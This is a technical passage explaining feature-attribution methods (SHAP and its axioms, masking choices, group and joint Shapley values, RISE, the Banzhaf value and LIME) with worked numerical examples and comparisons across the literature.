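Equal division explains why the AND and OR models of the previous section get the same scores. In the AND model, the pair has a dividend of 1 and each feature gets half of it. In the OR model, each feature has a dividend of 1 by itself and the pair has −1, so each feature gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. SHAP avoids the misleading zeros that the pure and full effects produced, but we can't tell from a score of 1/2 whether the two features need each other or can replace each other.

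Enouen and Liu prove a general version of this limitation: SHAP values can reliably settle questions about how a model behaves only if its features don't interact. They suggest checking for this by training an additive model (a sum of one-feature curves) on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original model, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy on that data. Additive models often pass on tabular data, but Enouen and Liu found a large accuracy gap in classifying bird photographs. Passing the check isn't conclusive when features are correlated, because conditional masking creates interactions even in additive models. For example, the model x₁ + x₂ from the first section, with conditional values of 4, 7, 7 and 8, has a pair dividend of −2.

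Contributions can also cancel. In the model x₁ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ from the end of the previous section, SHAP includes feature 1's contributions of 2 and 0, which the pure and full effects miss, but it weights them equally, so feature 1 still gets 1. The interactions do affect the scores of features 2 and 3, 1/2 and −1/2. In the film review that Fumagalli and colleagues analysed, the word "but" had a positive SHAP value despite its negative pure effect, mainly because of its interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable".

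### The four axioms

Many rules would average a feature's contributions in some way. The usual argument for Shapley's is that no other rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(D) − v(none).
- Symmetry: two features get the same score if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Null feature: a null feature gets 0, as it does under any weighting of the common form.
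- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the scores. The scores for a forest that averages its trees are then the averages of the trees' scores.

The axioms determine the weights. In a game worth 1 when every feature in some set L is on and 0 otherwise, features outside L never change the value, so the null-feature axiom gives them 0. The features in L are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency makes each score 1/|L|. Any game is a constant plus a weighted sum of such games, with the dividends m(L) as the weights. By linearity, each feature's score must be the sum of m(L)/|L| over the sets L that contain it. This sum is the Shapley value, and no other coalition weights produce it for every game.

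The Shapley value belongs to two larger families of rules, each obtained by dropping one axiom. Dropping symmetry allows some arrival orders to be more likely than others. Dropping efficiency instead gives the semivalues, whose weights can vary with coalition size in ways other than the Shapley value's. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) sorts these families by axiom and covers distributional values, a recent extension of the theory to probabilistic models.

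Lundberg and Lee use a different list of conditions in their uniqueness theorem. They require local accuracy, which is another name for efficiency, missingness, which gives 0 to features absent from the input, and consistency: if a feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, its score must not fall. The theorem also needs symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee claim is redundant given the other conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) disprove this claim in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* with a product of three features. If we always add the features in the order 1, 2, 3 and record the changes, the scores are 0, 0 and 1. This fixed-order rule meets all three requirements, yet the Shapley values are 1/3 each. Sarpong and Commey still give the theorem without symmetry in their 2026 survey.

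### Baseline, marginal and conditional SHAP

The axioms apply only once we have chosen v, so each masking method has its own "unique" Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional masking, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) points out that KernelSHAP in practice draws absent features from the marginal distribution. TreeSHAP, a fast exact algorithm for tree models, has a marginal version and a version that estimates conditional averages from the training rows in each branch.

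We can see how much this matters with the model F = x₁, which ignores x₂, at the point (4, 4). The two features are the correlated ones from the first section (means of 2, correlation 0.5).

| Masking | Both off | Only 1 on | Only 2 on | Both on | SHAP of 1 | SHAP of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, b = 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Marginal | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

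Conditional SHAP gives feature 2 a score of 0.5 even though the model never uses it. This is consistent with the null-feature axiom because knowing x₂ changes the expected prediction, so feature 2 isn't null in the conditional game. The axiom is about v, but readers may mistake it for a statement about the model.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. Seven of its ten features had a coefficient of zero, and conditional SHAP gave all seven a nonzero score. Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute over whether this is a fault. Some researchers want an explanation to reveal proxies, as when a lender's model uses postcodes in place of race. Others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot affect the output. Before choosing a masking, a user has to decide whether the explanation should reflect the information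 in a feature or the model's use of it.

Conditional SHAP is also difficult to estimate. The obvious method is to average the predictions over the training rows that share the known values. But if every feature is continuous, each value may occur in only one row. The first feature added then leaves only the row being explained, so it gets the whole difference between that row's prediction and the average prediction. Each feature comes first equally often, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi tried including rows with nearby values, which helped, but the scores depended on how close the values had to be.

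Even with perfect estimates, duplicating a feature changes the SHAP values. Kumar and colleagues prove this in general, and a product of two features is a simple example. Let F = x_A × x_B, with independent features of mean 0, explained at (1, 1). The expected prediction is 0 until we know both features, so each gets 1/2. Then add a third column, C, that is an exact copy of B. Knowing either B or C reveals x_B, so A completes the product unless it comes first in the order. A therefore gets 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. The predictions haven't changed, but B's share has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, even counting its copy. If B were a protected characteristic, two audits of the same predictions could differ just because one dataset had an extra column.

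Marginal SHAP avoids crediting unused features but runs the model on impossible inputs. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the third feature is the product of the first two. Drawing it independently produces rows that break this rule, and the model was never trained on such rows. They also cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

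Sundararajan and Najmi prefer baseline SHAP, for which they prove a uniqueness result about the model itself. The result requires linearity, null feature, symmetry and two further conditions. Changing a feature's units must not alter its score, and if the model never decreases in a feature, raising that feature's value must not lower its score. The result leaves the choice of baseline open, so a bank explaining a refused loan could set the baseline for age to the applicant's own age. Age then gets a score of 0, and all the credit goes to features the applicant could change. Where no baseline stands out, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over many, which is marginal masking.

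### Whether the axioms suit model explanation

Payments to employees who share a bonus have to add up to the bonus, but it is less obvious that feature importances have to add up to anything. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that interactions give us reason to expect importance to be non-additive, and that there is no clear reason for the axioms to refer to every possible submodel. It also asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. It means that adding the feature changes v by 7.2 on average over random arrival orders, but few people who use a model would be looking for that average.

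Il Idrissi and colleagues, by contrast, regard efficiency as the one axiom that matters for explanation, because it ties the scores to a quantity someone wants to explain, such as a prediction or its variance. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) replaces efficiency with a looser condition that allows the scores to add up to a different total. Il Idrissi and colleagues seem to have the better case for local explanations, since someone who asks why a patient's risk is 18 points above average wants an account of those 18 points. The total matters less for choosing which features to keep.

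Scores for unused features also cause the most harm in feature selection. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that, with SAGE's value function, a feature is guaranteed a score of 0 only if it is independent of the outcome and all the other features. In an example from Il Idrissi and colleagues, the model is x₁ + x₂, and a third, unused feature has correlation ρ with x₁. The unused feature's Shapley share of the prediction variance is ρ²/4. At ρ = 0.8, the shares of x₁, x₂ and the unused feature are 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16. Proportional marginal effects, another allocation rule, gives 0.50, 0.50 and 0. Those shares also add up to 1, so efficiency isn't the reason the unused feature gets credit under the Shapley rule.

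Symmetry has critics too. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) calls the four axioms too restrictive for model explanation and proposes using only orders that fit what we know about causes. For example, if B causes its copy C, we can keep only the orders in which B arrives before C. C then always gets 0, and if the remaining orders are equally likely, A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3 in the product example. The scores then depend on how much causal knowledge the user has, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

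The uniqueness theorem still holds despite these objections. For a given v, the Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties, but the theorem gives no reason to accept the weights if we don't want all four.

### The Shapley value of a group

For a group S of s features, the corresponding rule is the Shapley generalised value, which Marichal and colleagues proposed in 2007. There are d − s features outside the group, so a coalition T can have any size from 0 to d − s. Each size gets a total weight of 1/(d−s+1), and coalitions of the same size share it equally:

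w(T) = 1/(d−s+1) ÷ C(d−s, t) = t!(d−s−t)!/(d−s+1)!.

These are the Shapley weights for a game with d − s + 1 players, in which the members of S are merged into a single player. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, therefore call the resulting value the Merge Shapley value.

For S = {1, 2} in the running example, the players are the merged pair, feature 3 and feature 4. The pair contributes 3 to the empty coalition, 4 to {3}, 3 to {4} and 4 to {3, 4}, so

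φ({1, 2}) = 1/3 × 3 + 1/6 × (4 + 3) + 1/3 × 4 = 3.5.

The separate SHAP values of features 1 and 2 add up to 11/3, but the pair scores 7/2 when merged into one player. Both totals include the full dividends of {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, which sum to 3. They differ only in their share of the dividend of {1, 2, 3}. Features 1 and 2 each get a third of it as separate players, or 2/3 together, but only 1/2 when merged, because the pair then splits it equally with feature 3. The difference of 1/6 goes to feature 3, whose score rises from 4/3 to 3/2. Grouping columns can therefore change the scores of features outside the group.

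Kępczyński and Skibski give the general rule. If q of the members of L belong to S, their separate scores together include q/|L| of the dividend m(L), while the merged score includes 1/(|L|−q+1) of it. The second fraction is never larger, and it equals the first when q is 1 or when all of L lies inside S. Merging therefore lowers a group's score if its members have positive interactions with outside features, and raises it if those interactions are negative.

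They also object to merging. Suppose features 1 and 2 together produce one unit, features 3 and 4 together produce another, and nothing else has any value. The merged score is 1 for both {1, 2} and {1, 3}, although removing {1, 2} destroys one unit and removing {1, 3} destroys both. Their alternative, the Union Shapley value, removes the members one by one and adds up each member's Shapley value just before its removal. It gives 1/2 to {1, 2} and 1 to {1, 3}. In the running example, feature 1 has a value of 11/6, and feature 2 has a value of 1 after feature 1 is removed, so the pair gets about 2.83. This is less than the 3 that the pair contributes when all other features are off, because the Union Shapley value counts only half of the pair's own dividend. Any weighted average of joint marginal contributions counts that dividend in full, so the Union Shapley value falls outside the common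 formula.

### Joint Shapley values

The generalised value scores one group at a time, and the scores of all the possible groups don't add up to anything in particular. *Joint Shapley Values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) defines scores for many overlapping sets that together account for the prediction. It adapts Shapley's axioms to sets of up to k features, where the user chooses k. Under joint efficiency, the scores of all these sets add up to v(D) − v(none). Under the joint null axiom, a set gets 0 if adding it as a whole never changes v, even if its members matter individually. The paper keeps linearity, extends symmetry to sets, and also requires that relabelling the features makes no difference. For each k, only one rule satisfies all these axioms, and with k = 1 it is the ordinary Shapley value.

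This rule can also be described in terms of features arriving at random. At each step, a non-empty set of at most k features arrives, drawn at random from all such sets of features that haven't arrived yet. A set's joint Shapley value is the change in v when it arrives as a unit, averaged over all runs, with runs where its members arrive any other way counted as 0.

With four features and k = 2, the first arrival is one of ten sets (four single features and six pairs). The weights for S = {1, 2} are as follows.

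1. The pair arrives first with probability 1/10.
2. Feature 3 arrives first with probability 1/10, and six sets can follow it, so the pair arrives just after feature 3 with probability 1/60. The same holds for feature 4.
3. Features 3 and 4 arrive before the others with probability 1/10 as a pair and 2/60 one at a time, or 2/15 altogether. Three sets can follow, so the pair comes next with probability 2/45.

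The pair's joint Shapley value is 3 × 1/10 + (4 + 3) × 1/60 + 4 × 2/45, or about 0.59. The others follow in the same way:

| Set | Joint Shapley value, k = 2 |
|---|---|
| {1} and {2} | 0.98 each |
| {3} | 0.69 |
| {4} | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 0.59 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 3} | 0.48 each |
| {1, 4} and {2, 4} | 0.28 each |
| {3, 4} | 0.22 |

Before rounding, the ten scores add up to 5. The pair {1, 2} scores far less than its generalised value of 3.5 because its weights add up to only 8/45, the probability that the two features arrive as a pair. Dividing the pair's score by that probability gives its average contribution when it arrives, about 3.34, and restores the form of the common formula. The table shows why we should compare sets of the same size. The pair contributes more than feature 1 at every coalition the pair can join, but feature 1 scores higher because a single feature is more likely to arrive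 as a unit.

Joint Shapley values measure how much a set of features matters, whereas interaction indices measure how much combining the features adds to or subtracts from their separate effects. Harris and colleagues compared the two on a random forest that predicts Boston house prices. With k = 2, the share of lower-status residents and the number of rooms had the highest joint Shapley values, 0.63 and 0.56, and the pair ranked third with 0.30. The same pair ranked only 16th on an interaction index, Shapley–Taylor. In a simulation with the model x₁ + x₂ and data in which x₂ = 1 − x₁, each feature had a joint Shapley value of 0.122, and the pair had a value of 0 because the two features always sum to 1.

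The number of sets grows quickly with k, and the scores become small when there are many features. In a film-review model with 1,004 words, "disappointed" had a joint Shapley value of −0.00002, and the pair "won't" and "disappointed" had +0.00000006. The signs make sense, but numbers this small are hard to use for anything except ranking. Harris and colleagues recommend starting with ordinary Shapley values, using k = 2 to look for strong pairs, and increasing k further only if a particular question requires it.

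## Averaging over random masks: RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) also averages over many coalitions, but it draws them by randomly and independently choosing whether to include each part of an image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) designed it for image classifiers, and it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. In one of their examples, a network detects a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the heat map for "cow" shows that it mistook the one black sheep for a cow.

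### The procedure

1. Draw a coarse grid and set each cell to 1 (keep) with probability p and to 0 (remove) otherwise, independently of the other cells.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly from one cell to the next.
3. Cut out a window of the image's size, at a random offset of up to one cell in each direction. This window is the mask.
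4. Multiply the image by the mask, so that pixels under a 0 turn black. Run the model and record its score for the class of interest.
5. Repeat with N masks. For each pixel i, average the mask values weighted by the scores, and divide by p:

S(i) = 1/(N·p) · Σ score(n) · mask(n, i), summed over the N masks.

Petsiuk and colleagues use a 7 by 7 grid, p = 1/2 and images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels, and the enlarged grid measures 256 by 256. They run 4,000 masks for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. Patch-Occlusion with a 16-pixel patch needed 196 to 729 runs. Even 8,000 random masks leave some noise in the map.

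The coarse grid reduces the number of possible masks and avoids small scattered changes to pixels, which can shift a classifier's score erratically. An independent coin toss for each pixel would allow 2^50,176 different masks, far too many to sample well. Interpolation also avoids the sharp edges that a grey square adds in Patch-Occlusion.

The score can be any number the model produces. For a captioning model, Petsiuk and colleagues record the probability of the next word and get separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the same street scene. In the same paper, they introduced the insertion and deletion metrics for judging heat maps.

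### What the average estimates

Suppose first that the masks have no smooth edges and no shift, so each of d units is simply on with probability p and off otherwise. A mask value is then 0 or 1, and step 5 averages the scores of the masks that keep unit i. With enough masks, RISE gives

S(i) = E[v | i on].

To relate this to marginal contributions, we also need the average over the masks that remove i. The other units' coins don't depend on i's coin, so a coalition T of t other units has probability p^t (1−p)^(d−1−t) in both cases:

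E[v | i on] = Σ p^t (1−p)^(d−1−t) · v(T ∪ {i}),

E[v | i off] = Σ p^t (1−p)^(d−1−t) · v(T),

with both sums over all T ⊆ D∖{i}. Their difference, β(i), is

β(i) = Σ p^t (1−p)^(d−1−t) · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)].

This has the common form, since the weights are the probabilities of all possible T and add up to 1. The overall average mixes the two cases:

E[v] = p · E[v | i on] + (1−p) · E[v | i off].

Substituting E[v | i off] = E[v | i on] − β(i) and rearranging gives

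E[v | i on] = E[v] + (1−p) · β(i).

RISE is therefore a weighted sum of marginal contributions plus a constant, E[v], that is the same for every unit. Because of this constant, raw RISE doesn't fit the common formula. A null feature has β(i) = 0, so its RISE score is E[v], whereas any weighted sum of its marginal contributions would be 0. Setting v(none) to 0 doesn't remove the constant, because E[v] averages over all coalitions, not just the empty one.

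### The Banzhaf value

At p = 1/2, every coalition T has the same weight, 1/2^(d−1), so β(i) is the average of feature i's marginal contributions. This average is called the Banzhaf value. Gevaert and Saeys trace it to work on voting by Penrose in 1946 and Banzhaf in 1965. If every coalition of the other voters is equally likely, a voter's Banzhaf value is the probability that their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

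Covert and colleagues point out a connection between the Banzhaf value and RISE, which averages over only the coalitions that include i. They add that the Banzhaf value did not motivate RISE, although it had already appeared in machine learning. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015) proposed a measure of feature influence that reduces to the Banzhaf value when each feature is either present or absent.

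In the running example, the values of the eight coalitions of features 1, 2 and 3 add up to 15, so E[v] = 15/8 = 1.875. The four coalitions with feature 1 have values 1, 3, 2 and 5, which average 2.75. The four without it have values 0, 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.

| Feature | Mean when on (raw RISE) | Mean when off | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
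| 3 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 0 |

Each raw score equals 1.875 plus half the Banzhaf value, so both rank the features in the same order. The Banzhaf values add up to 4.75 instead of 5 because the Banzhaf value doesn't satisfy efficiency.

The Banzhaf value instead satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that if we merge two features into one player, the merged player's value is the sum of the two separate values. When we merge features 1 and 2, the merged player's contributions average 3.5, which equals 1.75 + 1.75. Under SHAP, the merged and separate totals differed. As with SHAP, merging can still change other features' scores, and here feature 3's Banzhaf value rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

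### Reading the heat map

Feature 4 has no effect on the model, yet its raw RISE score is 68 per cent of the highest score. A raw map doesn't show the score at which a pixel stops mattering, and that score varies from image to image. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, report raw values from 0.016 to 0.023 for one traffic sign and from 0.375 to 0.550 for another. The lowest score for the second sign is about 16 times the highest score for the first, mainly because the model is more confident about masked versions of the second sign.

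Their remedy, debiased RISE, subtracts the mean score when the pixel is off from the mean when it is on, which gives β(i). It needs no extra model runs. In step 5, we replace the factor mask/p with

(mask − p) / (p(1−p)).

At p = 1/2, the debiased formula multiplies each mask's score by +2 if the pixel is on and by −2 if it is off, whereas the original formula uses +2 and 0. Debiasing doubles the gap between the highest and lowest pixel values, to 0.014 for the first sign and 0.35 for the second.

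Debiased scores also have a meaningful sign. In a map for the class "suit", the area around a necktie has negative values, so showing it lowers the score for that class on average. In a raw map, such an area is only darker than its surroundings, so we can't tell whether it counts against the class or has no effect.

Rescaling a map for display can hide all this again. Maps are often stretched so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the running example, this turns both the raw and the debiased scores into 1, 1, 0.71 and 0, because they differ only by a constant and a factor. The null feature gets 0 only because it has the lowest score. If we add a fifth feature with a Banzhaf value of −1, the null feature's stretched score rises to 0.36, and a viewer could easily think it has a minor influence. Stretching also makes the maps of the two traffic signs equally vivid,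 although the effects in one are 25 times as large. A colour scale centred on 0 and shared between images avoids both problems if the constant is removed first.

Adding up raw scores over a region is also misleading, because the sum includes the constant once for every pixel. The raw scores of features 3 and 4 add up to 4.375, more than feature 1's 2.75, although their Banzhaf values add up to 1.25. A large patch of empty sky could likewise get a higher total than a small object.

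The constant can also make RISE look more stable than it is. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) compares how strongly different methods can amplify changes in the model's outputs, and one of its measures is half as large for RISE as for the Banzhaf value. But the differences between features are also half as large in a raw map at p = 1/2, so the smaller value is hardly an advantage.

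Software packages implement RISE differently. xaitk-saliency's *RISEStack* applies the debiased formula by default. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* keeps the constant and leaves out the division by p, so with its default of p = 1/2 the scores are half of those in the original formula, but their ranking is the same. It also passes the model's outputs through a sigmoid function before averaging. If the model would normally turn its outputs into class probabilities in another way, this changes the value function and may change the ranking.

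All of these scores depend on filling the masked areas with black. Hatakeyama and colleagues therefore extended RISE to fill them with red, green, blue, white or black at random, and made a separate map for each colour. One model misclassified a "priority road" sign as a "no vehicles" sign. The red map showed that a red centre would have raised the score for the correct class, which suggests that the model lacked a colour cue that overexposure may have washed out.

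### Where the weight lies

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition equal weight, so most of its weight falls on medium-sized coalitions, which far outnumber very small or very large ones. With 49 grid cells, a given cell can join coalitions of 0 to 48 others. At p = 1/2, the number of others switched on has a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5, so about 97 per cent of the weight falls on coalitions of 17 to 31 cells. SHAP gives each of the 49 possible sizes equal weight, so these 15 sizes receive 31 per cent of the total.

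The weights differ greatly for very small and very large coalitions. SHAP gives the empty coalition a weight of 1/49, while the Banzhaf value gives it 1/2^48, or about one in 280 trillion. SHAP puts 20 per cent of its weight on coalitions of nine or fewer cells, but a run of 8,000 random masks has about a 4 per cent chance of including any mask with so few cells on. RISE therefore measures how much a cell matters when roughly half of the image is visible, and barely measures its effect when the image is nearly empty or nearly complete.

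For example, suppose a classifier recognises an object that covers ten cells. It outputs 1 if enough of those cells are visible and 0 otherwise, so the other 39 cells have no effect. A cell's Banzhaf value is then the probability that revealing it changes the output from 0 to 1, when every mask of the other cells is equally likely.

| Cells needed out of ten | Banzhaf value of each cell | SHAP value of each cell |
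|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

If one visible cell is enough, a cell makes a difference only when the other nine are all off, which happens in one in 512 masks. If all ten are necessary, the other nine must all be on, which is just as rare. In both cases the object almost disappears from the map, although the output depends only on the object. If five cells are enough, the ten scores add up to 2.46, more than twice the output. SHAP keeps the object visible but, as with the AND and OR models, gives all three classifiers the same scores.

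### Smooth and overlapping masks

Actual RISE masks depart from the independent on-off units of the derivation. Interpolation gives most pixels a mask value between 0 and 1, which dims them without removing them, so a mask no longer corresponds to a coalition. Pixels close to each other also get similar mask values. With such masks, the average in step 5 converges to

S(i) = E[score] + Cov(score, mask at i) / p.

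Debiasing still removes the constant. But the covariance equals p(1−p)β(i) only if the mask values are 0 or 1 and independent. Otherwise, it also includes the effects of pixels whose mask values are correlated with pixel i's.

A toy model shows how far the effect of one pixel can spread. Let the output be the brightness that the mask leaves in a single white pixel. With independent on-off pixels, debiased RISE gives that pixel 1 and every other pixel 0. For smooth masks, we can work out the covariance one direction at a time. Averaged over random shifts of a full cell, it is 2/3 of p(1−p) for a point with itself, 1/6 for two points one cell apart, and 0 from two cells on. Multiplying the horizontal and vertical factors gives these debiased scores away from the image's edges:

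| Position | Debiased RISE score |
|---|---|
| The white pixel | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 |
| One cell to the side | 1/6 × 2/3 = 1/9 |
| Two or more cells to the side | 0 |

The only pixel that matters gets less than half of its true effect, and a pixel about 32 positions away, which has no effect, gets a quarter as much. On a 7 by 7 grid, the blur around a single pixel spans up to four cells, more than half the width of the image. Hatakeyama and colleagues mention an argument for this smoothing, which is that pixels near an important pixel are often important too. That seems reasonable for photographs of large objects, but it is risky where fine detail matters, as in a medical scan with a small lesion. A finer grid reduces the blur but requires more units and more masks.

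### Changing the keep probability

The choice of p determines which coalitions dominate. With 49 cells, a mask keeps about 5 cells on average at p = 0.1 and about 44 at p = 0.9. In terms of Harsanyi dividends, the p-weighted Banzhaf value is

β(i) = Σ m(L) · p^(|L|−1), summed over all L that contain i,

because the other |L| − 1 members of L are all on with probability p^(|L|−1). In the running example, features 1 and 2 get 1 + p + p², and feature 3 gets 1 + p².

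| p | Raw RISE of features 1 and 2, 3, 4 | β of features 1 and 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.31, 1.22, 0.31 | 1.11, 1.01, 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.75, 2.50, 1.88 | 1.75, 1.25, 0 |
| 0.9 | 4.51, 4.42, 4.24 | 2.71, 1.81, 0 |

β approaches the pure effect as p approaches 0 and the full effect as p approaches 1. A low p therefore highlights redundant evidence, such as cells that are each enough to identify an object, while a high p highlights cells that matter only together. The choice of p can also change how features rank. In the model x₁x₂ + 0.4x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of 0, feature 1 gets p and feature 3 always gets 0.4, so feature 1 ranks below feature 3 when p < 0.4 and above it when p > 0.4.

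A high p also flattens the raw map, because the factor 1 − p shrinks the differences between features. At p = 0.9, the null feature's raw score is 94 per cent of the highest. Debiasing therefore matters more as p rises.

The effect of changing p depends on the software. DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* tunes p automatically by default, so two images may get different weightings. Facebook's documentation describes p as the probability of removing a cell, but its code keeps each cell with probability p. The two agree at the default of 1/2, but setting p to 0.1 to remove a tenth of the image removes nine tenths of it.

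Averaging β over all values of p between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value. The average of p^(|L|−1) is 1/|L|, which is the share of a dividend that SHAP gives to each member. For feature 1, the average of 1 + p + p² is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, which is the feature's SHAP value. So if RISE with independent on-off units drew a new p at random for every mask, and debiased within each value of p, it would estimate SHAP.

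## Fitting a weighted regression: LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Like RISE, LIME runs a model on randomly masked inputs, but it then fits a linear model to the outputs and uses the coefficients as scores. The fit gives more weight to masked inputs that resemble the original, and a function called the kernel sets these weights. The choice of kernel determines whether LIME matches the common formula.

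### The procedure

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default steps for images:

1. Divide the image into d superpixels with a segmentation algorithm, by default one called quickshift.
2. Draw random masks, 1,000 by default. Each mask switches each superpixel on or off with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
3. For each mask, fill the superpixels that are off with a replacement colour, run the model and record its output for the class of interest.
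4. Measure how far the mask is from the original image. For a mask with t superpixels on, the cosine distance is 1 − √(t/d), which is 0 for the complete image and 1 for the empty one.
5. Convert the distance into a weight with the exponential kernel π = exp(−distance²/(2ν²)). The width ν is 0.25 by default.
6. Fit the linear model v ≈ b₀ + Σ βᵢZᵢ, where Zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is on and 0 if it is off. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The default is λ = 1.
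7. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually the top five.

Before the final fit, users can add a feature-selection step that keeps a few superpixels and gives the others a score of 0. The calculations below omit this step.

For text, each distinct word is a feature. The software draws the number of words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then chooses which words. Nearly empty and nearly complete texts are therefore much more common than if a coin toss decided each word, so the results for images below don't automatically apply to text.

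For images, LIME by default fills each removed superpixel with its own mean colour, as *Inpainting Insights* (2026) also notes. This fill depends on the pixels it replaces, which breaks the requirement from the first section that a coalition's value should not depend on absent features. It can also remove very little, because quickshift groups pixels of similar colour into superpixels. A uniform red patch stays the same when LIME fills it with its mean colour, so it gets a score near 0 even if the classifier relies on it.

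### Solving the regression

Suppose there is no ridge penalty and the number of samples is unlimited. All 2^d masks are equally likely in step 2, so weighting each squared error by π has the same effect as drawing masks Z with probabilities proportional to π and weighting the errors equally. Because the kernel depends only on how many features are on, every Zᵢ has the same variance a, and every pair has the same covariance c.

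At the best fit, the errors are uncorrelated with each Zᵢ, which gives one equation per feature:

Cov(Zᵢ, v) = Σⱼ βⱼ Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) = (a − c)·βᵢ + c·B,

where B is the sum of all the scores. Adding up the d equations gives

Σⱼ Cov(Zⱼ, v) = (a + (d−1)c)·B.

We can solve this for B and substitute the result into the first equation:

βᵢ = [Cov(Zᵢ, v) − k · Σⱼ Cov(Zⱼ, v)] / (a − c), with k = c/(a + (d−1)c).

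The covariance of Zᵢ and v equals a times the difference between the average of v when feature i is on and the average when it is off. If the entries of the mask are independent, c and k are 0 and the score equals that difference, as in debiased RISE. Otherwise, the term with k corrects for the tendency of features to be on or off together.

For the running example with four features, the default kernel gives these weights:

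| Features on | Weight of each coalition | Number of coalitions | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.135 | 4 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 0.503 | 6 | 37.6% |
| 3 | 0.866 | 4 | 43.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |

These shares give a = 0.2265, c = −0.0237 and k = −0.1526. The covariances with v are 0.3994 for features 1 and 2, 0.2288 for feature 3 and −0.1293 for feature 4. The formula gives scores of 2.14, 2.14, 1.46 and 0.03 for features 1 to 4. With 1,000 samples, the default ridge penalty would shrink the scores by only about 1 per cent.

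The scores add up to 5.78, although the prediction is only 5 above the baseline. The fitted model has an intercept of −1.18, so its output for the input being explained is 4.60, which doesn't match the prediction either.

### Kernels that reproduce other methods

Covert and colleagues show that regression without a penalty gives the scores of several other methods when we choose the right kernel.

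| Kernel | Score of feature i |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for every coalition | Banzhaf value |
| Equal weight for sizes d−1 and d, none for the rest | Full effect, as in occlusion |
| Equal weight for sizes 0 and 1, none for the rest | Pure effect |
| Shapley kernel, with an exact fit at the empty and complete coalitions | SHAP value |

The first row follows from the formula above, because equal weights turn each feature on independently with probability 1/2. More generally, the kernel p^t (1−p)^(d−t) turns each feature on independently with probability p, and the regression then gives the p-weighted Banzhaf value from the previous section.

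The second and third rows need no averaging. There are d + 1 coalitions of size d−1 or d, and the linear model has d + 1 coefficients, counting the intercept, so it can fit all of them exactly. Switching feature i off in the complete input lowers the fitted value by βᵢ, so βᵢ equals v(D) − v(D∖{i}). The same argument for coalitions of size 0 or 1 gives v({i}) − v(none).

The Shapley kernel is

π(T) = (d−1) / [C(d, t) · t · (d−t)],

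where t is the size of T. Enouen and Liu trace this regression to Charnes and colleagues in 1988. Lundberg and Lee built KernelSHAP on it. The kernel is infinite for the empty and complete coalitions, so the fit must be exact there: the intercept is v(none), and the scores add up to v(D) − v(none). The regression therefore has efficiency built in.

With the total fixed, the other coalitions only determine how the features share it. For each feature, let Sᵢ be the sum of π(T)·v(T) over the coalitions of sizes 1 to d−1 that contain i, and let S̄ be the average of these sums over all features. The solution is

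βᵢ = [v(D) − v(none)]/d + (Sᵢ − S̄) · d/(d−1).

In the running example, coalitions of one or three features have weight 1/4 each, and pairs have weight 1/8 each. The four sums are 3.5, 3.5, 3.125 and 2.125, with an average of 3.0625. Each feature starts with an equal share of 5/4, and the corrections are +7/12, +7/12, +1/12 and −5/4. The results are 11/6, 11/6, 4/3 and 0, which match the SHAP values from before.

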